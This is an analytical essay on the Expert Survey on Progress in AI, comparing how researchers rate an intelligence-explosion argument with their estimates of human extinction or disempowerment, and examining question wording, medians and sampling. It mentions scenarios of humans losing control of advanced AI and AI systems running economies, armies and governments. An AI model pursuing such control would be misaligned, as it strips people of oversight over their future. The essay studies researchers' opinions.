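# Belief in an intelligence explosion and estimates of human extinction in surveys of AI researchers

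## The surveys and why the two answers are compared

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire about the future of artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it with various collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time contacting researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Many of the questions are about when AI will be able to do things like fold laundry, write a best-selling novel or replace surgeons. A few are about how likely it is that AI systems doing research would set off a runaway acceleration of progress, an "intelligence explosion", and that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad.

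In 2023 the median researcher gave a stated argument for an intelligence explosion an "even chance" of being broadly correct, and put 5% on a long-run outcome labelled "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the two figures a few pages apart. Read together, they look like a single view, that an intelligence explosion is as likely as not and that humanity would very likely survive it.

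But possibly few respondents hold that view. A median is the middle answer to one question when all the answers are put in order of size, and the person who gives the middle answer on the explosion can be far from the middle on extinction. Perhaps the researchers who think an explosion is likely also put 20% or 30% on extinction, while their colleagues put close to zero. Or the two answers may be unrelated. Either pattern could produce medians of an even chance for an explosion and 5% for extinction.

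### Intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and HLMI

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build even better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) attributes to both Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom the conclusion that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make.

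Good wrote about how intelligent machines would become, while the ESPAI version is about how fast technology would advance. In that scenario, AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements speed up further improvements, and this feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Here, "intelligence explosion" means a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes many times faster within a few years.

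A *fast takeoff* is a passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI in months or a few years. The term describes the speed of the change and leaves the mechanism open. People often, and understandably, use it interchangeably with "intelligence explosion", since an explosion is the best-known way to get a fast takeoff. But a single algorithmic discovery, or a sudden large increase in computing power, might in principle take AI just as far without a loop. A loop could also start and then stall before it produced anything vastly superhuman, for example because experiments take time or chips run short.

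The surveys use *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, as the starting point for most of these questions. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. So a society that could automate all its work but chose not to would still have HLMI. The definition doesn't imply an intelligence explosion, because progress could continue at an ordinary pace for decades after HLMI arrives. AI Impacts can therefore ask respondents to assume HLMI exists and estimate how fast progress would be afterwards.

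### Why the link matters

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 50% and the chance of human extinction at 5%. If she thinks AI could cause extinction only through an explosion, with a 10% chance if one happens, then evidence that lowers her explosion estimate to 20% should lower her extinction estimate to 2%. But she may instead worry about dangers that could arise at any speed, such as people handing over one decision after another to systems with the wrong goals. If she puts the chance of extinction at 5% with or without an explosion, the same evidence should leave that estimate unchanged. This difference matters in the debate of late 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who expects that systems produced by the feedback loop behind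 an explosion could very easily overpower human civilization. METR had just concluded that AI development at the company Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and a sceptic of explosion scenarios objected that the METR report "is missing too much". That objection is also a reason to lower an extinction estimate that depends on an explosion, but someone who fears a gradual loss of control can accept it and remain just as worried.

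### Who answered

Researchers had asked about both subjects in one questionnaire before ESPAI existed. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about when HLMI would arrive, how quickly superintelligence would follow and what risks they saw. The experts expected superintelligence to follow HLMI in less than 30 years.

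ESPAI chooses its experts more transparently. AI Impacts emails the people on major venues' author lists whose addresses it can find, so nobody has to judge who counts as an authority.

| Wave | Fieldwork | Authors invited | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | somewhat higher than in 2023 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, papers of 2021 | 738 | 17% |
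| 2023 | October 2023 | six venues, papers of 2022 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | the same six venues, papers of 2023 | 2,052, with 1,580 in the analysis | 10% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reported the results of the 2016 survey. Six years later, AI Impacts again surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, with almost the same questions. The team split these authors at random with another group that was running its own survey, and contacted about 4,271 people, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It received 738 responses, some of them partial.

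In 2023 the team added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, which roughly quadrupled the number of respondents. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) answered at least one question. Before the main mailing, the team ran a pilot with two random groups of 1,003 addresses and offered payment to only one group. After comparing the response rates, it offered everybody $50. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, which makes the 2023 answers easier to compare with earlier ones.

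The survey's 15% response rate is unremarkable for a mailing of its size. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. Larger mailings had lower rates, and the expected rate for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people was roughly 10%. A slightly later survey of AI researchers, which recruited in a similar way and ended up 53% larger, got 4%. Still, about 85% of the researchers who received an invitation did not answer, and critics have suspected that worried researchers are more likely to respond. This dispute matters mainly for the extinction figures.

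The 2024 wave took much longer to come out. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the newest ESPAI data were more than 18 months old on the day they appeared. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the details. The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, then removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. That is a loss of 472 respondents, nearly a quarter, and it makes the 10% response rate hard to interpret, because the figure includes people who should never have received the questionnaire. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the final number. (AI Impacts also calls the 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is difficult to square with the 2,778 respondents of its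 own previous wave.)

The 2024 sample probably has too few people from the companies building the most advanced systems. Portfolio, citing the survey team's caveats, reports that these companies publish less and less at the six venues, and only researchers who publish there are invited. This matters for questions about AI speeding up AI research, because researchers at those companies can see whether it is happening. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape AI's effects on the world.

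### Random assignment of questions

Each ESPAI respondent sees only part of the questionnaire. At several points, the survey randomly selects which topic, or which wording of a question, the respondent sees next. In 2023, most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents.

The intelligence explosion was one of the topics that AI Impacts asked only some respondents about. It had three questions on the topic and gave each respondent at most one. The argument described above was rated by 299 people, while 298 gave probabilities for a dramatic speed-up of technology and 282 gave probabilities for machines vastly better than humans at all professions, for a total of 879, a little under a third of the sample. Everyone received the "extremely bad" question, and 2,704 people answered it. Later in the questionnaire, each respondent also received one of three differently worded questions that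 ask about extinction more directly.

Hardly any respondents who saw the question skipped it, though small numbers like 299 have led some readers to think that most did. AI Impacts points out in the FAQ that, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The 299 were chosen at random, so they are a fair sample of all the respondents. With 299 answers, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, against about 2 points with 2,704. The smaller sample alone therefore makes the "even chance" in the puzzle considerably less precise than the 5%.

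Randomly assigning people different questions keeps the survey short and helps show how much the wording matters. Randomly assigned groups should hold much the same opinions, so a large gap between their answers has to come from the questions. In 2023, AI Impacts gave half of the people who got the HLMI question probabilities and asked for years ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"). It gave the other half years and asked for probabilities. The first group placed the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group placed it 34 years away.

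Answers to another pair of questions differed even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the date by which they gave the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation was 2116, although an occupation would seem to be made of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. The gap remained in 2024, when the dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. If phrasing can move a date by decades, we may learn little about what people believe from a difference of a few percentage points between their answers to two questions about catastrophe.

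Random assignment of questions determines which comparisons can be made between belief in an intelligence explosion and estimates of extinction. Nobody in 2023 both rated the explosion argument and gave a probability for vastly superhuman machines, so we can't tell from the data whether people who accept the argument also expect such machines soon. Most other pairs of questions do overlap, and who answered both is random, because each random assignment was made independently of the others. The exception is the choice between naming years and naming probabilities, which stayed the same for each respondent throughout to avoid confusion. In the 2022 wave, people who had taken part in the 2016 survey, or in a related one from 2019, got their old questions again instead of a new random assignment, so that AI Impacts could follow the same individuals over time.

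Every respondent was asked the "extremely bad" question, so nearly all of the 299 people who rated the explosion argument in 2023 must also have given a probability for an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts has published each respondent's anonymized answers online.

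## What the intelligence-explosion questions measure

AI Impacts used three questions about an intelligence explosion in its survey waves from 2016 to 2023 and kept them almost unchanged. It never simply asked for the probability of an explosion. The median answers range from 10% to 80%, depending on the question and its time frame. Comparing belief in an explosion with estimates of extinction therefore requires first deciding which of these answers counts as belief.

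### The three questions

In the *argument question*, AI Impacts asks respondents to judge this argument: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. In less than five years, this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than ten times faster). Respondents answer "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" by choosing one of five bands, from "Quite unlikely (0-20%)" to "Quite likely (81-100%)".

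In the *speed-up question*, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and estimate the chance that machine intelligence will make the worldwide pace of technological progress "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)". They give one estimate for the first two years after HLMI arrives and another for the first thirty years.

The *superintelligence question* has the same assumption and the same two windows, but it is about the machines themselves. Respondents estimate the chance that machine intelligence will be "vastly better than humans at all professions", which AI Impacts explains as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". (Müller and Bostrom had asked experts something similar in 2012 and 2013.)

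Only the argument question mentions a feedback loop, and technology could speed up dramatically without one. HLMI is cheaper than human labour by definition, so companies could run millions of copies as researchers and get a large one-off jump in the pace of technology, even if those copies never improved AI itself. A respondent who expects this but not an intelligence explosion should still give a high answer to the speed-up question. That question also gives the factor of ten only as an example ("e.g."), so a respondent who considers a tripling dramatic could count it.

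The words "or vastly cheaper" broaden the superintelligence question in a similar way. A machine that drafts contracts no better than a good lawyer, but at a thousandth of the price, meets that half of the definition. Since HLMI already beats human workers on quality and cost at every task, a steep fall in running costs might be enough to make it "vastly better". A yes for the two-year window would describe a fast takeoff if the question left out those words, but as worded it may describe HLMI followed by much cheaper chips.

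The speed-up question also counts from the arrival of HLMI, when an explosion could already be well under way. HLMI requires machines that can do every task, including surgery and house wiring, and AI might take over nearly all research before it can do those. It is hard to say how a respondent who expects this should answer, since the big increase would already have happened. Probably few respondents expected this in 2023. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to be able to do all but six of 39 tasks within ten years. They thought it would fold laundry as well as a shop employee in that time, but would take longer to write a publishable machine-learning paper.

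### The answers from 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts published the 2016 and 2022 answers side by side. The table adds those from 2023.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Argument is broadly correct** | | | |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
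| *All answers of 41% or above* | *51%* | *54%* | *53%* |
| **Dramatic speed-up, median** | | | |
| Within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Vastly better machines, median** | | | |
| Within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

For 2024, Portfolio reports the dates respondents gave for HLMI, their extinction estimates and their preferred pace of progress, but nothing on the intelligence-explosion questions. The latest answers available for comparison are therefore from October 2023.

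The answers barely changed in seven years. The share of respondents who gave the argument at least a 41% chance was 51%, then 54%, then 53%. These differences are smaller than the margin of error on the 2023 figure alone. Only one of the four forecast medians ever changed.

This stability seems odd, because researchers who think AI will take over AI research decades sooner might be expected to become more confident of an explosion too. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer. The 50% date for automating the job of AI researcher moved about 22 years closer, according to Grace and colleagues. The 22-year figure is an average that excludes extreme answers and covers only respondents who named years for fixed probabilities.

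The answers to these questions need not change when forecasts of HLMI's arrival do. The two forecast questions count time from HLMI, whenever it arrives, and the argument question has no date. A researcher can move her HLMI forecast from 2060 to 2047 without changing her mind about the two years after HLMI. The flat answers are consistent with respondents taking the questions' conditions seriously, but also with respondents giving the subject little thought and falling back on round numbers. Either way, the answers can't show whether researchers expect an explosion sooner than they used to.

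### How even is the "even chance"?

The median answer to the argument question is "even chance" (41–60%) in every wave, but it falls near the bottom of that band. In 2023, 47% of respondents chose one of the two lower bands, which puts the median at about 43% if the people in the "even chance" band are spread evenly across it. In 2016, 49% chose the lower bands, and the same calculation gives 41%.

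The question received 299 answers, which gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a different random sample could easily have produced 51% or 52% instead of 47%. The median answer would then have been "Unlikely", and the usual summary of the survey would be quite different, although hardly anybody's opinion would have changed.

A mean is less sensitive to where the boundaries between the bands happen to fall. Nobody gave an exact percentage, so it takes an assumption, and the simplest is to put everybody at the midpoint of the band they chose. For 2023 this gives

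0.23 × 10 + 0.24 × 30.5 + 0.24 × 50.5 + 0.20 × 70.5 + 0.09 × 90.5 ≈ 44%.

The same calculation gives a mean of about 44% for 2016 and 45% for 2022. The 2023 mean would be 34% if every respondent had meant the lowest number in their band, and 54% if every respondent had meant the highest. So the average respondent probably thinks the argument is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

The average describes few of the respondents, however. In 2023, the four lower bands each got between 20% and 24% of the answers, and the top band got 9%. Three quarters of the respondents chose something other than "About even chance". Respondents disagree about the argument rather than sharing the same uncertainty about it.

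Although 53% of respondents gave the argument at least a 41% chance, nearly half of them chose "About even chance", so the figure does not show that most AI researchers believe in an intelligence explosion. The share of all respondents who called the argument likely or quite likely was 29%, the same as in 2016.

### The reversed percentages

The journal article and AI Impacts' results pages give contradictory percentages for the answer options. In the article's appendix, Grace and colleagues print a bar chart of the answers on which the top option is "Quite likely (0-20%)" and the bottom one is "Quite unlikely (81-100%)". AI Impacts' results pages have the percentages the other way round.

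This would matter a lot if respondents had seen the labels on the chart and chosen their answers by the numbers. In that case, 71% of them rather than 53% would have given the argument at least a 41% chance of being correct in 2023, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the answer ranges, would rise from 44% to about 57%.

Respondents almost certainly saw the percentages paired with the correct answers. The 2022 questionnaire, which AI Impacts has published as exported from its survey software, confirms this for that year, with options running from "Quite unlikely (0-20%)" to "Quite likely (81-100%)". For 2023, AI Impacts lists the same labels alongside the results and describes the questions as nearly identical to those of earlier waves, so it would be very surprising if respondents had seen anything else. Whoever drew the chart most likely attached the percentages to the bars in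 the wrong order. The bars themselves are correct, and so is the sentence underneath, which is based on the verbal labels rather than the percentages.

The percentages matter more here than on most scales of this kind because the words are ambiguous. "Quite likely" is meant to be stronger than "Likely", but many English speakers use "quite" to mean "fairly" and would rank the two the other way. Respondents who saw "(81-100%)" next to the option could tell which meaning was intended. AI Impacts calls this top band "very likely" in its summary of the 2022 results.

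### Accepting the argument but doubting its condition

The argument begins with "If AI systems do nearly all research and development". Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will ever do nearly all research, and an 80% chance of the tenfold acceleration if it does. It isn't obvious which band she should choose.

If she takes the "if" literally, she answers 80% and ticks "Likely". Her doubts about whether AI will do the research don't affect her answer, because the argument is conditional on AI doing it.

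If she takes "broadly correct" to mean that the argument describes what will happen, both parts must come true for it to be correct. The probability of that is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, so she ticks "Unlikely".

(A logician could even defend "Quite likely". In elementary logic, an if-then statement is false only when the condition holds and the consequence fails. She gives that a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, which leaves 94% for the statement being true. Probably very few respondents reasoned this way.)

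So one researcher with one set of beliefs could give an answer in any of three bands. The literal answer of 80% seems best, because the question is about a conditional argument whose conclusion is only that the loop *could* make progress ten times faster. Someone who thinks the loop would usually stall but might occasionally take off can also accept that conclusion. On this reading, a high answer commits a respondent to little, so it is striking that 47% still found the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be correct. Those respondents would be doubting the mechanism itself, for example because they think experiments would take too long or good ideas would become harder to find.

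Still, a busy respondent may well treat the question as a forecast, since most of the survey consists of forecasts. Grace and colleagues also describe it in those terms. They introduce it as being about the possibility of an explosion after HLMI is hypothetically achieved, and under the bar chart they describe the answers as views on whether progress *becomes* more than ten times faster within five years of HLMI. The question respondents read was about a feedback loop that *could* speed up progress this much in less than five years once AI does nearly all research, and it did not mention five years from HLMI.

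HLMI and AI doing nearly all research are similar but distinct conditions, because HLMI can exist without anybody using it. Governments or companies might keep humans in charge of research long after machines could do it better, for example because they fear this loop. A researcher who expects that should give a high answer to the argument question, where she assumes that AI does the research, and a lower one to the speed-up question, where she assumes only that it could. By contrast, a researcher who doubts that AI will ever be able to do the research has to set that doubt aside in the speed-up question, because she is instructed to assume HLMI.

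In the 2022 questionnaire, the definition of HLMI heads the block that contains all three questions, but only the two forecast questions include the instruction to assume that HLMI will exist. People who received the argument question may therefore have seen the definition without being told how to use it.

After this block of questions, AI Impacts offered respondents two optional text boxes, one for how they had interpreted the questions and one for the considerations that had mattered to them. Even a few dozen comments could show whether people who chose "Unlikely" doubted the feedback loop or doubted that AI would ever do the research. AI Impacts' results page for 2022 gives only the percentages and medians for these questions.

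### Can an even chance go with 10% or 20%?

The medians seem to conflict at first. Researchers give an argument for a tenfold acceleration about an even chance of being correct, but their median estimate is 20% for a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI and 10% for machines vastly better than humans in the same period.

Part of the difference comes from the time allowed. The argument question covers just under five years, while the forecast questions cover two and thirty. AI Impacts didn't ask for a five-year forecast, but the other two give a rough one. A straight line from 20% at two years to 80% at thirty passes through 26% at five. That line probably rises too slowly at first, though, since someone who expects machine intelligence to transform technology would presumably expect more of the change in the first decade than in the third. If instead every doubling of the time since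 HLMI adds the same number of percentage points, the five-year figure is 40%, close to the 43% or 44% for the argument. For vastly better machines, the same two methods give 15% and 27%.

The conditions could account for the rest. A researcher might give a 50% chance that the loop would produce the tenfold acceleration within five years of AI taking over nearly all research, and so answer "About even chance" to the argument question. She might also put 50% on people handing research over to machines within a few months of HLMI and, if they do, 40% on the dramatic speed-up arriving within two years of HLMI. Her answer to the two-year speed-up question is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, which matches the median. Most of her remaining doubt is about timing, so she can also answer 80% for thirty years.

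One person could therefore hold the median views on both the argument and the speed-up without contradiction. The medians don't show whether anyone does, because they come from separate groups of people, and the two-year and thirty-year medians may belong to different respondents. The five-year figures are only a check on whether the answers are roughly compatible, and they depend heavily on the choice of curve.

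The two thirty-year medians are harder to reconcile with each other. Respondents gave 80% to a dramatic speed-up of technology within thirty years of HLMI, but only 60% to machines that are vastly more capable or vastly cheaper than humans. Even if technology improved ten times faster for only the last ten of those years, that would amount to a century of progress at the old pace. It would be strange if machines that were already better and cheaper than people at everything did not become vastly cheaper after that much progress.

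Some respondents may have assumed that the cost of energy and materials would limit how cheap physical work could become. Others may have overlooked "or vastly cheaper" and pictured a godlike intelligence, which sounds less likely than fast technological progress. Still others may have been thinking of a speed-up much smaller than tenfold. The gap appeared in every wave from 2016 to 2023 (30 points in 2016 and 20 points since), so chance is a poor explanation.

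Misunderstanding of the answer format is also an unlikely explanation. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues excluded 555 answers from 206 people to questions about dates, because the probabilities fell as more time passed, which is impossible. They excluded no answers to the intelligence-explosion questions, because none were invalid. Respondents may still have pictured very different things when they read "dramatically increase" or "vastly better".

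### Two years or thirty

Researchers can sound confident or sceptical depending on whether a summary reports the thirty-year or the two-year medians. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported the "about even chance" for the argument alongside the two thirty-year medians, and wrote that the median respondent thinks both vastly better machines and a dramatic speed-up will "probably" come within thirty years of HLMI. She left out the two-year medians. Someone reading only that post could easily conclude that most of the field expects an intelligence explosion.

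The journal article includes both windows, and Grace and colleagues conclude in it that the median participant "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion" but gave the possibility substantial credence. All the medians are the same as in 2022. The article's conclusion is the better supported of the two, because slow progress can also satisfy the thirty-year version of the superintelligence question. Machines could improve slowly for 29 years after HLMI before they counted as vastly better than humans, and that would not be an explosion or a fast takeoff.

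None of the questions directly measures the probability of an intelligence explosion. The argument question comes closest to describing the feedback loop, but respondents may have rated the reasoning rather than the chance of an explosion. The 20% figure for a speed-up within two years is a forecast, but respondents could count a speed-up that involved no feedback loop, and the question excludes an explosion that takes four years. The closest figure for a fast takeoff is the 10% probability of vastly better machines within two years. This is probably too low, because a takeoff that lasts three or four years is still fast.

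Both forecasts also assume that HLMI will exist. A researcher who gives HLMI a 70% chance of ever arriving, and a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years if it does, would answer 20% to the speed-up question, even though her overall probability of both events is 14%.

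## What the extinction questions measure

AI Impacts asks every respondent the "extremely bad" question and one of three questions that name human extinction. The reported medians are all 5% or 10%, which makes the answers look more alike than they are. Respondents may have had different disasters in mind.

### The four questions

For the "extremely bad" question, respondents are told to assume that "HLMI will at some point exist". They then estimate how good or bad its overall long-run impact on humanity will be by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

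Grace later found it unclear how bad "extremely bad" was meant to be, so in 2022 she added two questions that specify the outcome. In the *any-cause wording*, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the *control wording*, they estimate the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause the same thing. In 2023 AI Impacts added the *100-year wording*, which is the any-cause wording with "within the next 100 years" at the end. About half of that year's respondents got the any-cause wording, and about a quarter got each of the others.

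None of these three wordings is conditional on HLMI being developed. A researcher who thinks HLMI will probably never exist can therefore give a lower probability, whereas for the "extremely bad" question she has to assume that it will exist. Her answers to the three wordings can also include disasters caused by weaker systems, such as one that helps a terrorist group design a virus.

### The answers by wave

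The figures below come from Grace and colleagues, AI Impacts and, for 2024, Portfolio. The pooled row for 2023 is a weighted average of the results for that year's three question wordings.

| Question | Wave | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" | 2016 | – | 5% | – | – |
| "Extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| "Extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
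| Any-cause | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| Any-cause | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Any-cause | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | – |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| *Three wordings pooled* | 2023 | 2,637 | – | 16.6% | 47% |
| *Three wordings pooled* | 2024 | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |

(Grace and colleagues write in one place that the shares in the last column are for answers "greater than" 10%. They must mean 10% or more, because otherwise the median for the control wording would be above 10%.)

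The median answer to the "extremely bad" question has been 5% in every survey, but other parts of the distribution have changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Grace reports that 25% of respondents in 2022 put the chance at zero, which leaves only 27% who answered between zero and 10%, the range that contains the median.

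Respondents who are optimistic overall can still give a high answer to this question. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

On the any-cause wording the median did move, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, which sounds as if researchers had become twice as worried. But a blogger, thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, had already noticed that the 2023 median was oddly sensitive. Hardly anyone answers 7% or 8%. If 47% of respondents say 10% or more, the median is 5%, and if 51% do, it jumps to 10%. The pooled answers moved by about that much between the two waves, from 47% to 51%, while the pooled mean rose from 16.6% to 18.2%. So researchers probably did become more worried in 2024, but only a little. (The many respondents whom AI Impacts removed from the 2024 sample also make small changes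 harder to trust.)

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gives very high answers. Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents in 2024 gave a probability of at least 25%, so they account for at least 6.5 points of the 18.2% mean. Portfolio gives no 2024 result for the "extremely bad" question, so the latest answers to that question are from 2023.

A survey outside the ESPAI series got a lower figure from a very similar group. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 took part. The survey used the same five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%, as Grace and colleagues report. The median for "extremely good" was 20%, the same as in the 2016 ESPAI and twice as high as in 2022 and 2023. Grace describes the question as similar but not identical to hers, so the wording may explain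 part of the gap. The 5% figure still comes from only one survey series and is not a settled fact about the field.

### A higher answer to a narrower question

The control wording covers only some of the disasters that the any-cause wording covers, because extinction from a failure to control advanced AI is also extinction caused by AI advances. It should therefore get an equal or lower probability, but its median was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, against 5% for the any-cause wording. Grace called the 2022 result weird, and suggested that different people had received the two questions and that the median was close to the divide between answers of 5% and 10%.

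The 2023 figures support her. With the any-cause wording, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% with the control wording. The difference has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points at these group sizes, so chance could have produced it. The control wording also had the higher figure in 2022, which is a little suspicious, but those groups had only 149 and 162 members.

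If the share of all researchers who would answer at least 10% really is 4 points higher for the control wording than for the any-cause wording, then at least 4% of researchers would give 10% or more to the narrower disaster and less than 10% to the broader one. Those answers would be inconsistent, because the broader disaster includes the narrower one.

Comparing random groups reveals little about whether individual respondents were consistent. No respondent saw both wordings, so nobody gave contradictory answers. Someone who would answer 5% to one question in isolation and 10% to the other might notice the inconsistency if shown both. Equal medians would not have shown that respondents were consistent either, because individual mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out.

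thezvi suggests that the control wording may have set off the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people find a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. "AI advances" is abstract, while humans losing control of a machine is easy to picture. thezvi also considers the possibility that the wording made respondents think about a danger they would otherwise have overlooked. In that case the answers to the control wording would be the better considered ones, and the any-cause answers would be too low.

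Respondents might also have read the control wording as a conditional question, roughly "if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is it that this will cause extinction?" Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of losing control, and a 10% chance of extinction if that happens, would then answer 10%, although her probability that both happen is 3%. The answers don't show how many people read the question this way.

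The 100-year wording got lower answers than the any-cause wording, as expected, because it covers a shorter period. The mean answer was 14.4%, and 41% of respondents gave at least 10%. The two wordings' means are close enough to suggest that respondents place most of the danger within the next century.

### Extinction, disempowerment and other disasters

Newspapers often describe all these answers as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. But none of the questions asks about extinction alone.

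*Extinction* means that no humans are left. Under *permanent and severe disempowerment*, people may survive in large numbers, but they have lost control of their future and cannot regain it, for instance because AI systems run the economy, the armies and the governments. Other outcomes could be extremely bad but fit neither definition. For example, a dictator who used AI to make his rule permanent would leave some humans in power, and an engineered virus might kill a billion people before the survivors rebuilt.

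Many researchers are concerned about such disasters. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these, 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share said so of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. These ratings combine how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, so they can't be used to divide the 5% among scenarios.

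In the journal article, Grace and colleagues note that the "extremely bad" question and the three extinction wordings got similar answers. They think this might mean that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or comparable disempowerment. Grace is more cautious in the FAQ that AI Impacts published later. She writes that one of the survey's main weaknesses is that it is "not entirely clear" which extremely bad outcomes researchers have in mind. Literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, she adds, because some respondents mentioned other risks in their comments and AI researchers often seem more worried about other things. She also warns that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment", so shortening the result to "risk of extinction" could be misleading.

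The caution seems right to me as a reading of the numbers, and the answers aren't very similar apart from their medians.

 

The mean was 9% for the "extremely bad" question and 16.6% for the three extinction wordings together. One would expect the first figure to be higher, because "extremely bad" should include extinction and disempowerment along with other disasters. That question also assumes HLMI, which should raise the figure further.

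In 2023 the same people answered both questions, so differences between random groups can't explain the discrepancy. About 1,230 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment, and about 1,020 gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. So at least 200 people must have given 10% or more to extinction or disempowerment but less than 10% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

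Some of these researchers may have answered consistently. A researcher who expects the worst danger to come from AI systems weaker than HLMI, such as one that helps to create a pandemic, can leave that danger out when answering a question about the impact of HLMI. Another may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad. If she imagines machines making every important decision while people live long and comfortable lives, she might rate that outcome "on balance bad", or even "on balance good".

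The format probably affects the answers too. The "extremely bad" question lists the disaster last among five outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 100%, so respondents can give it a higher probability only by giving less to other outcomes, such as growth in human flourishing. The extinction question presents only the disaster, and respondents reach it at the end of the survey, after spending a quarter of an hour thinking about advanced AI.

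A figure for extinction alone has to come from other respondents. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked forecasters and experts how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The group of AI experts was small, and the margin of error on its median runs from about 0.5% to 10%. Their 3% is therefore compatible with literal extinction making up most of the 5% in ESPAI or very little of it.

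### Who takes part

The most common objection to the extinction figures is that worried researchers may be more willing to answer the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face says she ignored her invitation and suspects the survey attracts junior researchers and people "keen to have their voices heard". Scepticism clearly kept Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, out of the sample. He read the questions and declined because many of them seemed to him to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

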